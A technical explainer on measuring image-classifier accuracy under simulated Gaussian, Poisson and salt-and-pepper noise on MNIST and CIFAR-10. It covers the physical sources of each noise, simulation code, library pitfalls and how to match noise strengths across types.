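# Testing image classifiers against Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise, and how training regularisers change the result

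## What a noise test measures

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs labelled pictures through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. Accuracy is the share of pictures that the trained classifier labels correctly, measured on a test set of pictures not used in training.

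A noise test repeats this measurement after adding random errors to the pixels of the test pictures. The labels stay the same because a moderately noisy picture of a cat still shows a cat. Clean accuracy and noisy accuracy can differ widely. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained a standard 18-layer network on clean photographs of ten kinds of object. It labelled about 93% of clean test photographs correctly. When they turned a fifth of the pixels black or white, accuracy fell to about 25%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

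### The two datasets

Most experiments in this field use one of two collections of very small pictures. MNIST holds handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as a list of 784 numbers. The handwriting came from employees of the US Census Bureau and from high-school students. Each digit is scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred in the larger frame, which leaves a bright stroke on a background that is mostly pure black. The task is easy by current standards. A simple linear classifier gets about 12% of the test digits wrong, while a single good convolutional network (a network that slides small filters across the picture) gets about 0.25% wrong.

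A classifier's test score depends on how closely the test pictures resemble the training pictures. Before MNIST existed, researchers trained systems only on digits written by census workers and reached error rates below 1% on digits from the same source. On digits written by students, the error rose to about 10% because the students wrote differently, even though no noise had been added. MNIST mixes the two sources for this reason.

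CIFAR-10 is a harder dataset of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky's early convolutional network had a test error of 18%, or 11% when the training set also included altered copies of its images. By 2021 the best published error was 0.5%. An overall error rate doesn't show differences between classes. The network that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained correctly classified 96.5% of the cars and 83.7% of the cats.

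Both datasets store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 gives the pixel scale, on which 0 is black and 1 is white. All noise levels below are on this scale unless stated otherwise.

Training on small pictures takes little compute, so Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues could train ten networks for every setting they tried and separate the effect of the noise from random variation between runs. The two datasets also complement each other, because noise whose strength depends on brightness will affect them very differently. A photograph contains a full range of shades, whereas most pixels in an MNIST digit are at one end of the scale.

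### Where the noise comes from

Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise have different physical causes. Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, describe how errors enter a digital camera's signal at each of three steps: photons release electrons in the sensor, circuits turn the collected charge into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a number.

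Poisson noise, or shot noise, enters first and would occur even in a perfect sensor. Photons arrive at random moments, so the number that lands on a pixel during an exposure varies even if the scene and lighting stay fixed. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, an undated draft chapter of a photography textbook, compares a bright pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average with a dark one that collects 100. Their standard deviations are 100 and 10, so the bright pixel has more noise in absolute terms but an error of only 1% of its value, against 10% for the dark one. A pixel that receives no light has no shot noise, so Poisson noise leaves the black background of MNIST images unchanged.

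Gaussian noise models the errors that a camera's electronics add to an image. Heat frees electrons in the sensor even without light, and this dark signal doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming. The capacitor that collects the charge resets to a slightly different voltage each time, an error that Konnik and Welsh put at about 50 electrons in sensors without a correcting circuit. The amplifier adds thermal noise. *Read noise* is the part of the total that does not depend on the light. The sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which is the usual justification for simulating electronic noise with normal random numbers. When few photons arrive, a fixed amount of electronic error is large relative to the signal, which explains why *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) associates Gaussian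 noise with low light.

A real camera produces both noises at once. Independent variances add, so the variance of a pixel is roughly a constant (the read noise) plus a term proportional to brightness (the shot noise). In the textbook chapter's burst of 50 photographs of one motionless scene, the measured variance rises in a straight line with brightness until the brightest pixels begin to saturate. A test with Gaussian noise therefore isolates the constant term, and a test with Poisson noise isolates the term that grows with brightness. Konnik and Welsh note that a normal distribution approximates the Poisson distribution well when a pixel receives more than about 1,000 photons, so the difference between their shapes matters mainly in dim light, where the approximation is poor.

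Salt-and-pepper noise, or impulse noise, leaves most pixels unchanged and replaces the rest with black or white. *Impulsive noise removal from color images with morphological filtering* (2017) attributes it to faulty sensor elements and to bit errors in transmission, and lists car ignition systems, industrial machinery, power lines and lightning among the sources of interference. A single bit error can badly corrupt a pixel, because flipping the leading bit of a stored byte changes the pixel's value by 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

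Faulty pixels also accumulate as a camera ages. Theuwissen (2005), in *Influence of Terrestrial Cosmic Rays on the Reliability of CCD Image Sensors*, found that white pixels appear even in sensors left unused on a shelf, and traced most of them to neutrons from cosmic rays. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage*, report that the rate is higher for smaller pixels. They calculated that 128 "hot" pixels in a 20-megapixel camera give a 4% chance that two fall within the same block of 5 by 5 pixels. When that happens, the camera's processing can spread the damage over a block of 16 by 16.

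A noise test is far from a simulation of an ordinary camera. The 128 hot pixels are about six in every million, while Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues corrupted one pixel in five. Simulated noise is independent from pixel to pixel and from picture to picture, but real noise is not always so. A hot pixel stays in the same place in every photograph, and small differences between the amplifiers that serve a sensor's columns leave faint stripes. A CIFAR-10 image is also a larger photograph scaled down, which typically averages many original pixels into one and cancels most of the camera's independent noise. Noisy accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will perform with a particular camera. The test is better suited to comparing training methods, which requires little more than adding the same, exactly known amount of noise to the test images for two classifiers that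 differ only in their training.

### Average case and worst case

The word "robust" has two common meanings in this literature, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich define *corruption robustness* as an average. Let *f* be the classifier, let *D* be the distribution from which pictures *x* and their labels *y* come, and let *C* be a set of corruptions, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is then

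$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)\,\big].$$

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy on pictures altered by corruptions drawn at random from *C*. Noisy accuracy estimates this quantity when *C* is narrowed to one kind of noise at one strength. A classifier's robustness is defined only with respect to the chosen corruptions. Nobody knows how often each corruption occurs in the world, so in practice the test designer picks the corruptions and weights them equally.

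*Adversarial robustness* is accuracy in the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

where δ is a change to the pixels and *b* is a small budget that limits its size. (The subscript *p* says how to measure size; *p* = 2 is ordinary Euclidean length.) Taken literally, the formula applies a single δ to all pictures. Experimenters usually grant the adversary more than that and let it pick a new δ for each picture, with full knowledge of the classifier's weights, and "adversarial accuracy" below has this stronger sense.

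The effect of a perturbation depends heavily on its direction. Suppose a classifier separates two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of *d* pixel values, with weights *w*. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ changes that sum by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. The noise has a length of about σ√*d*, but most of it lies in directions that don't affect the sum. An adversary can point a perturbation of the same length entirely along *w*, which shifts the sum by σ√*d*‖*w*‖, or √*d* times as much. This factor is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10.

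Many neural networks are nearly linear close to any one image, so the lesson from linear models roughly carries over. A classifier can withstand a good deal of random noise and still fail under a tailored change too small for a person to notice. Poor adversarial accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how a classifier handles random noise, and accuracy under random noise is also weak evidence about adversarial accuracy. Only experiments can settle whether adversarial training also helps with random noise. Readers of older papers should check which kind of robustness is meant because, as Hendrycks and Dietterich observe, work on images has often used "robustness" to mean the adversarial kind alone. Speech recognition researchers, by contrast, have long concentrated on street noise and background chatter, which are always present, and have paid less attention to adversarial sound.

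### Regularisers and the question about them

A network with enough weights can fit its training pictures almost perfectly and still do worse on new ones. In the experiments of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, accuracy passed 99% on the training images but settled near 93% on clean images held back from training. The standard remedy is a *regulariser*, which constrains the model beyond fitting the training labels by adding a penalty to the loss, disturbing the network at random during training, or changing the training pictures. Regularisers were originally meant to improve accuracy on new clean pictures. The noise test also requires correct labels on pictures unlike those in the training set, so regularisers are a natural thing to try there too.

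Later sections examine four families of them.

- General-purpose regularisers, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), aim at clean accuracy, so that any gain under noise is a by-product.
- Adversarial training fits the model to images with small changes chosen to make it fail.
- Penalties on input sensitivity add a term to the loss that grows with how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the pixels.
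- Noise training puts random noise into the training images.

The question is which of these methods raises accuracy on noisy images, for which noise, and how much it lowers accuracy on clean images. When Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues added salt-and-pepper noise to 10 to 20% of the training images, accuracy on the fully corrupted test set rose from about 25% to about 91%. Clean accuracy fell from about 93% to about 91% at the strongest setting, a loss well worth accepting for anyone who expects salt-and-pepper noise. But the training and test noise were of the same kind and strength, so the result doesn't show how the network would handle Gaussian or Poisson noise, which disturb every pixel a little instead of destroying a few. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their benchmark largely because they want to measure how a classifier copes with corruptions that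 are new to it. Testing on the noise used in training may be enough for a camera with a known fault, but testing on other kinds of noise is more informative for a classifier that will meet unknown conditions.

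## Simulating the three kinds of noise

The appendix to *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) gives a complete procedure for adding noise to test images. The paper proposes a network layer based on Conway's Game of Life, but the noise procedure can be used with any classifier. It follows the noise definitions of Hendrycks and Dietterich and has five steps, whose order matters.

1. Scale: divide the stored values by 255 to put them on the pixel scale.
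2. Draw the noise and apply it to every pixel value.
3. Clip: set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
4. Round to 8 bits, so that every value is again one of the 256 levels that an image file can hold.
5. Normalise: subtract the mean of the training images' pixel values and divide by their standard deviation, exactly as in training.

```
x = stored_image / 255
y = add_noise(x)                      # one of the three below
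y = clip(y, 0, 1)
y = floor(255 * y) / 255
network_input = (y - train_mean) / train_std
```

Normalisation centres the inputs near zero, which helps a network train. MNIST's pixel values have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, and CIFAR-10's have a standard deviation of about 0.25 in each colour channel. Some experimenters normalise with round numbers instead. Cohen and Gilmore use 0.5 for both the mean and the standard deviation on MNIST, which puts black at −1 and white at 1.

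Cohen and Gilmore always round down, which darkens the image by half a level (0.002) on average. According to a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._misc*, rounding down yields 255 only for an input of exactly 1, so PyTorch multiplies by slightly less than 256 instead. The difference is negligible next to the noise, but two programs that convert differently won't produce identical files.

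Noise should generally be added after any resizing, because shrinking a noisy picture cancels part of the noise. A tutorial for TorchUncertainty, a Python library, resizes and crops the picture, converts it to the pixel scale and then adds noise. When the picture is enlarged, however, this order makes the noise too weak if the published σ refers to the small picture. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels has 49 pixels for each original one, and noise added at that size averages out to a seventh of its nominal strength over each block of 49. In both cases, the weakened noise makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

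The examples below use three pixels, stored as 0 (black), 128 (mid-grey) and 255 (white), which become 0, 0.502 and 1 when scaled to between 0 and 1. The noise levels are σ = 0.1, *c* = 50 and *p* = 0.07, the strongest that YAMLE applies to images of CIFAR-10's size. YAMLE is a Python library with code adapted from the original benchmark.

### Gaussian noise

$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

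```
y = x + sigma * normal(size = shape(x))
```

The code draws a separate number for each pixel and each colour channel. Suppose the draws for the three pixels are +0.08, −0.13 and +0.04. The black pixel rises to 0.08, or level 20 out of 255. The grey one falls to 0.372, or level 94. The white one reaches 1.04, and clipping returns it to 1.

Clipping has a large effect on black pixels. Half the draws are negative, and clipping cancels all of them, so the pixel can only get brighter. Unless σ is very large, its mean and its mean squared error are

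$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\varepsilon)]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\varepsilon)^2]=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Clipping halves the mean squared error of a black pixel and brightens it by 0.4σ on average. A white pixel darkens by the same amount. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, Gaussian noise therefore makes the background grey as well as grainy. At σ = 0.5, the average contrast between stroke and background falls from 1 to about 0.6.

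The shift matters because a network's filters combine neighbouring pixels, which reduces independent noise but not a shift they all share. Over a black patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the average rises by 0.4σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.12σ.

Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020), in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, tested one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10 with clipped Gaussian noise. At a noise level they give as 0.05, accuracy fell from 97% to about 18% on MNIST and from 87% to about 63% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger drop on MNIST to its uniform background, which fits the arithmetic above. But their MNIST network was fragile in general, since changing five or fewer pixels could also remove a large share of its accuracy, so the gap may be due as much to that network as to the dataset.

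On CIFAR-10, clipping has little effect at σ = 0.1 because few pixels are close to black or white. It matters much more at the levels Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues used, which go up to σ = 0.5. Their formula adds the noise without clipping. Applied as written at σ = 0.5, it pushes a mid-grey pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 in about 32% of draws. Clipping would cut that pixel's mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.13. Anyone who repeats the experiment with clipping therefore applies about half the noise power at this σ, and should expect different accuracies.

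Clipping makes extreme Gaussian noise resemble heavy salt-and-pepper noise. At σ = 1.2, the highest level Cohen and Gilmore use, clipping turns about two thirds of mid-grey pixels pure black or pure white.

A worse error is to skip clipping and convert straight to 8-bit integers. Negative values then usually wrap around, so −18 becomes 238 and a black pixel turns almost white. Half of MNIST's background pixels flip this way even at σ = 0.01. One sign of this error is that accuracy collapses on MNIST at the weakest noise setting but drops far less on CIFAR-10.

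### Poisson noise

$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(k/c),\qquad k\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x)$$

```
y = poisson(c * x) / c
```

The constant *c* is the average number of photons that a white pixel receives. At *c* = 50, the expected photon counts for the three pixels are 0, 25.1 and 50. If the actual counts are 0, 21 and 54, the new values are 0, 0.42 and 1.08, and clipping reduces the last to 1.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, which here is *cx*. Dividing the count by *c* divides the variance by *c*², which leaves *x*/*c*. The grey pixel's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The black pixel's variance is zero, so it never changes.

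On MNIST, therefore, Poisson noise changes only the stroke, while in a CIFAR-10 photograph it changes nearly every pixel, the bright areas most. Cohen and Gilmore observe that Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise eventually destroy the whole picture, whereas Poisson noise on a black background leaves the object recognisable. At their strongest setting, *c* = 0.4, two thirds of white pixels receive no photons and turn black. The rest receive at least one photon, and clipping sets them to white, so the digit becomes a scatter of white dots on a black background.

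Two popular libraries use the name "Poisson noise" for something else. The function in scikit-image's *Module: util* doesn't let the user set *c*. It counts the distinct values in the image and sets *c* to the next power of two, so a digit with 100 distinct shades gets *c* = 128 and a photograph with 200 gets *c* = 256. The resulting noise is mild, and its strength varies from image to image. If a Poisson test reports only one noise strength and accuracy hardly changes, it may have used this function.

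Albumentations' *ShotNoise* simulates the physics more closely than the formula above, which treats stored values as proportional to light. Image files store roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light intensity (gamma encoding), so Albumentations undoes the encoding, draws the photon counts and encodes the result again. For moderate noise, a stored value *x* then has a standard deviation of about 0.45*x*^(−0.1)/√*c*, which is nearly the same for all but the darkest shades. On photographs, the result resembles Gaussian noise more than the benchmark's Poisson noise does. Its strength setting is the reciprocal of the photon count, so the default range of 0.1 to 0.3 means *c* between 10 and about 3. A user who enters 50, intending *c* = 50, gets an average of 0.02 photons per white pixel, and accuracy falls to chance.

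### Salt-and-pepper noise

$$\tilde{x}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

```
u = uniform(0, 1, size = shape(x))
y = copy(x)
y[u < p/2] = 0
y[u > 1 - p/2] = 1
```

With *p* = 0.07, a draw of 0.98 turns the black pixel white, a draw of 0.61 leaves the grey pixel unchanged, and a draw of 0.02 turns the white pixel black. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each pixel's value over many draws, after clipping and before rounding.

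| Pixel | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | Poisson, *c* = 50 | Salt-and-pepper, *p* = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.040 ± 0.058 | 0 ± 0 | 0.035 ± 0.184 |
| Mid-grey (0.502) | 0.502 ± 0.100 | 0.502 ± 0.100 | 0.502 ± 0.132 |
| White (1) | 0.960 ± 0.058 | 0.944 ± 0.080 | 0.965 ± 0.184 |

Salt-and-pepper noise has a mean squared error of *p*/2 on a black or white pixel and *p*/4 on a mid-grey one, so it is harsher on MNIST than on photographs. Clipped Gaussian noise is harsher on photographs. Equal settings can therefore produce different amounts of noise across the two datasets and across the three kinds, so noise levels need matching before any comparison.

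Black dots are invisible against MNIST's black background, so nearly all the visible damage comes from white dots. At *p* = 0.07, about 22 black pixels turn white in a digit that has 630 of them. Cavey and colleagues tested the two colours separately by changing one to five pixels per image. On MNIST, black pixels had almost no effect, while white ones lowered accuracy by roughly 45%. On CIFAR-10, white pixels were again the most harmful, but lowered accuracy by only about 6%.

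A program can add salt-and-pepper noise to a colour image with one random draw per pixel or one per colour channel, and many papers don't say which. Drawing per pixel produces black and white dots. Drawing per channel produces brightly coloured dots, because it usually changes only one of an affected pixel's three colour values. At *p* = 0.07, the share of pixels with at least one changed value is 7% with per-pixel draws and 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%, with per-channel draws. Both methods replace 7% of all values and cause the same mean squared error, so neither is obviously harder for a classifier. Still, this difference alone can lead two studies with the same *p* to report different accuracies. Sample pictures are the quickest way to tell which method a study used.

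Cohen and Gilmore draw salt-and-pepper noise separately for each channel, as does the benchmark code in YAMLE. The image-processing library Kornia changes a chosen pixel in every channel, according to Kornia's *2D intensity transforms*, and Albumentations' *SaltAndPepper* also applies one pattern to all channels. NVIDIA's DALI library does the same by default but offers per-channel noise as an option. The formula of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues includes a pixel's row and column but not its channel, which suggests one draw per pixel. Their strongest setting, *p* = 0.2, would affect 49% of pixels if applied per channel.

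It can also be unclear whether *p* covers both colours or each one, and confusing the two doubles or halves the noise. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues define it as the total, but the caption of their settings table describes a total of 0.1 as mild, while the table lists 0.05. Their results cover 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, so the caption is probably wrong.

The value of "pepper" needs checking too. For images stored as decimal numbers, NVIDIA's default is −1, which is right only if black is −1. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), pepper changes a white pixel by 2 instead of 1, and it also alters MNIST's black background, which should stay the same. Clipping the noisy image to the 0 to 1 range fixes this. Without clipping, the classifier looks less robust than it is at every *p*.

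### Noise added after normalisation

Adding noise after normalisation, which is usually the last step in a training pipeline, puts the noise in the wrong units. On MNIST, σ = 0.5 added after normalisation amounts to 0.5 × 0.31, or about 0.15, on the pixel scale. On CIFAR-10 it amounts to about 0.12. The classifier therefore seems to tolerate three or four times as much noise as it does, and its accuracy curve looks stretched to the right compared with those from other studies. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues mention normalisation among their preprocessing steps, but their method section doesn't specify whether they normalised before adding the noise, so their σ values are hard to compare with those of other studies.

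Clipping makes the error of adding noise after normalisation worse. PyTorch's *GaussianNoise* expects values from 0 to 1 and by default clips its output to that range. In normalised MNIST images, black is −0.42 and white is 2.82. Clipping moves them to 0 and 1, which correspond to 0.13 and 0.44 on the original pixel scale, so a white stroke on black becomes mid-grey on dark grey. On CIFAR-10, clipping raises all values below the mean to the mean. Clipping changes the images even when σ is zero, so an easy way to test for the problem is to run the whole pipeline with zero noise and check that it reproduces the clean accuracy.

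That test misses the equivalent fault in salt-and-pepper noise, because at *p* = 0 no pixel changes. Kornia always sets the noisy pixels to 0 or 1, whatever the range of the image. On normalised MNIST images, its dots are the same dark and mid-grey, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. If an image has negative values, scikit-image treats its range as −1 to 1 and sets pepper to −1. On normalised CIFAR-10 images, its dots are dark and light grey instead of black and white.

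### Variance, defaults and random seeds

PyTorch and Kornia set the strength of Gaussian noise by its standard deviation (σ), whereas scikit-image uses the variance. A user who enters 0.1 in scikit-image and reports σ = 0.1 has actually tested σ = 0.32, which makes the classifier seem more fragile than it is. The default is σ = 0.1 in PyTorch and a variance of 0.01 in scikit-image, which is the same strength. Kornia's default is σ = 1, which nearly obliterates an image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

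Cavey and colleagues call their noise setting both a variance and a standard deviation, so their level of 0.05 could mean σ = 0.05 or σ = 0.22. They describe 0.10 as an unusually large amount of noise, which fits a variance (σ = 0.32) better. But their 63% on CIFAR-10 fits a standard deviation better, because Cohen and Gilmore's ordinary network, which had higher clean accuracy and was trained on extensively altered images, averaged only 69% over five levels from σ = 0.04 to 0.10. Until someone checks the code, these results can't be compared with other papers' results by noise level.

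Kornia's noise functions also change only half the images by default, because they are meant for varying training images. A test run with this default reports the average of clean and noisy accuracy. A classifier that scores 93% on clean images and 25% on noisy ones would appear to score 59%. However strong the noise, the figure would never fall much below 52%, halfway between 93% and the 10% expected from random guessing. An accuracy curve that levels off far above chance may be a sign of this problem. Kornia's parameter names can also be confusing, because *p* is the probability of changing an image at all, while "amount" is the fraction of pixels to replace.

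Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so reusing a seed reproduces the same noise. Cohen and Gilmore fix a seed for each noise type, strength and image, so that every network sees identical noisy images. To measure how much the draw matters, they repeated four comparisons with three fresh sets of noise. Their new layer's advantage, averaged over the five weaker noise levels, had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.26 percentage points between draws. Across separately trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, the same advantage ranged from 3.1 to 8.9 points. Fresh noise therefore adds little uncertainty to a test on 1,500 images, and fixing the seed removes that uncertainty without extra work.

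Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) published the corrupted test images as files in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*. The benchmark's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using stored images rather than generating noise during the test.

Resetting the seed before every image is a mistake, because every image then gets the same noise pattern. The test samples one pattern instead of thousands, so its result can change noticeably with the seed. A network trained this way can learn to ignore that one pattern and then fail on any other. Kornia has an option with a similar effect, which shares one noise pattern across a batch.

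Measuring the average absolute change per pixel value catches many of these errors. Under salt-and-pepper noise, a value *x* moves by *x* or by 1 − *x*, each with probability *p*/2, so the average change is exactly *p*/2 on any image. For Gaussian noise, it is 0.8σ for values far from black and white, and 0.4σ at black or white. Cohen and Gilmore used this measure to compare their images with MNIST-C, a published set of corrupted digits. Their salt-and-pepper noise at *p* = 0.17 changed pixels by 0.0851 on average, against 0.0849 in MNIST-C and 0.085 in theory. Their Poisson noise at *c* = 3 changed them by 0.0426, against 0.0425 in MNIST-C.

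## Choosing noise levels that can be compared

The settings for the three noises measure different things. σ is the typical size of an error, *p* is the share of values that the noise replaces, and *c* is a photon count that goes down as the noise gets stronger. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, σ = 0.1 changes nearly every value by a modest amount, while *p* = 0.1 leaves nine values in ten unchanged and sets the rest to the minimum or maximum. A classifier may therefore score higher at "Gaussian 0.1" than at "salt-and-pepper 0.1" only because the Gaussian noise was weaker.

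Comparing two training methods on one type of noise doesn't require converting noise levels to a common scale, because both methods are tested on the same images. The levels do need to be comparable when ranking noise types by difficulty or averaging accuracy over them. For example, if the Gaussian noise is so mild that every method classifies nearly every image correctly, differences between methods in their average accuracy on Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise will come almost entirely from the salt-and-pepper results.

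### Matching the squared error

The most common measure of noise level is the expected squared error per pixel value, which is the squared difference between the noisy and clean values, averaged over noise draws and over the whole set of images. Before clipping, this error has a simple formula for each type of noise.

For Gaussian noise it is σ². The Poisson variance, *x*/*c* for a pixel of brightness *x*, averages to mean(*x*)/*c*. Salt-and-pepper noise sends a value to 0 with probability *p*/2, for a squared error of *x*², and to 1 with probability *p*/2, for a squared error of (1 − *x*)². Adding the two cases gives

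$$\tfrac{p}{2}\,x^2+\tfrac{p}{2}\,(1-x)^2 \;=\; p\left(\tfrac12-x+x^2\right).$$

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) derive the same expression in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* when they work out how salt-and-pepper noise affects a training loss.

The conversion therefore needs only two statistics of the dataset, the mean of *x* and the mean of *x*², and the second is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. MNIST has a mean of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.308, so its mean *x*² is 0.112. CIFAR-10, with the three colour channels pooled, has a mean of 0.473 and a standard deviation of 0.252, so its mean *x*² is 0.287. To match σ = 0.1, the other two noises must have a squared error of 0.01:

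| Dataset | *c* = mean(*x*) / 0.01 | *p* = 0.01 / mean(½ − *x* + *x*²) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.131 / 0.01 ≈ 13 | 0.01 / 0.481 ≈ 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.473 / 0.01 ≈ 47 | 0.01 / 0.314 ≈ 0.032 |

The photon counts differ so much because black pixels have no Poisson noise. On MNIST, all the error must therefore come from pixels in the digit's stroke, and at *c* = 13 the noise on a white pixel has a standard deviation of 0.28.

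The settings also scale differently. Doubling σ quadruples the squared error, so to match it, *p* must rise fourfold and *c* must fall to a quarter. Salt-and-pepper noise reaches its maximum at *p* = 1, when none of the original image remains. For CIFAR-10, the squared error is then 0.314, which corresponds to σ = 0.56. Unclipped Gaussian noise above that level has no salt-and-pepper equivalent.

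Measurements support the formula. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, added salt-and-pepper noise to 500 CIFAR-10 images at five values of *p* from 0.01 to 0.22. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the squared error on a logarithmic scale. A PSNR of 20 decibels (dB) corresponds to a squared error of 0.01, and each further 10 dB divides the squared error by ten. When converted to squared error, their measurements agree with 0.314*p* to within about 6%.

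Clipping changes the MNIST figures considerably. About 80% of the pixels are black and lose half their squared error, and the rest lose between nothing and half, so Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 has a squared error of 0.005 to 0.006 after clipping. Clipping does not affect salt-and-pepper noise, so the matching *p* drops from 0.021 to about 0.011, which puts three or four white dots on the background of a digit. The matching Poisson setting hardly changes, because clipping also removes the upward half of the noise on white stroke pixels. It is *c* ≈ 14 if the grey pixels at the stroke's edges are spread evenly between black and white. The correction is small on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues measured 20.3 dB at σ = 0.1 and the formula gives 20.0 dB.

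Squaring the changes gives large ones heavy weight. Matching the average absolute change instead would pair σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with *p* = 0.16, five times the figure in the table. The choice of measure can matter even for a single classifier. *Mapper Based Classifier* (2019), which tests Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise on images of 28 by 28 pixels, notes slightly different robustness results depending on whether strength means the noise setting or the Euclidean length of the change.

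### Equal error, unequal difficulty

Take again a linear classifier, which decides by a weighted sum of pixel values. If pixel *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and independent noise of variance *v*ᵢ, the variance of the sum is

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,v_i .$$

If the size of the weights is unrelated to where the noise falls, only the total of the *v*ᵢ matters, so noises with equal squared error do equal harm. Noise that falls mainly on pixels with large weights does more harm than its squared error would suggest.

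Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extend this reasoning to neural networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to each image. They show that, with typical weights, the factor of about √*d* between random noise and the smallest harmful change holds for Gaussian noise however its variance is spread over the pixels. They tested the prediction on 30,000 photographs with VGG-19, a 19-layer network, using noise that resembled shot noise but fell only on nearly white pixels. The prediction roughly held, but images with many white pixels tolerated more noise than predicted, probably because white areas are often background, where the network's weights are small. MNIST should break the assumption of typical weights in the other direction, since Poisson noise there falls entirely on the digit.

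Salt-and-pepper noise fits the theory less well because it shifts the average value of a pixel by *p*(½ − *x*), which filters don't average away, and because each error is large, often too large for a linear approximation. It is hard to predict the direction of the resulting bias from theory, but Zhang and colleagues measured a striking case. Their classifier uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions, and scores 94.8% on clean CIFAR-10. The table shows its accuracy at five strengths of each noise, along with structural similarity (SSIM), a measure explained below.

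| Gaussian: squared error | SSIM | Accuracy | Salt-and-pepper: squared error | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 0.89 | 81% | 0.0030 | 0.90 | 93% |
| 0.0035 | 0.82 | 67% | 0.0089 | 0.75 | 87% |
| 0.0062 | 0.74 | 54% | 0.021 | 0.56 | 78% |
| 0.0076 | 0.71 | 46% | 0.040 | 0.41 | 64% |
| 0.0093 | 0.67 | 40% | 0.068 | 0.28 | 44% |

At a squared error of about 0.009, accuracy is 40% under Gaussian noise and 87% under salt-and-pepper noise. Accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise falls to 44% only when the squared error is about seven times as large.

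The gap is much smaller on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The same kind of classifier scores 54% there under mild Gaussian noise and 58% under salt-and-pepper noise of nearly equal squared error, although the scores are 5% and 18% at the harshest level. One likely reason is that CLIP reads images in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A CIFAR-10 image is first enlarged sevenfold, so each patch covers about five original pixels. At *p* = 0.03, roughly 85% of these patches contain no altered pixel, while Gaussian noise alters all of them. An ImageNet patch covers 256 pixels, so almost every patch contains an altered pixel under either kind of noise. A network that works directly on 32 by 32 pixels could behave differently.

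Poisson (shot) noise can also be easier for a classifier than its squared error suggests. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured the squared error of the standard ImageNet test set's noises on another photo collection. At the third of five severities, it was 0.026 for Gaussian noise and 0.028 for shot noise. But in *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy visibly degrades from the third severity under Gaussian noise and only from the fourth under shot noise.

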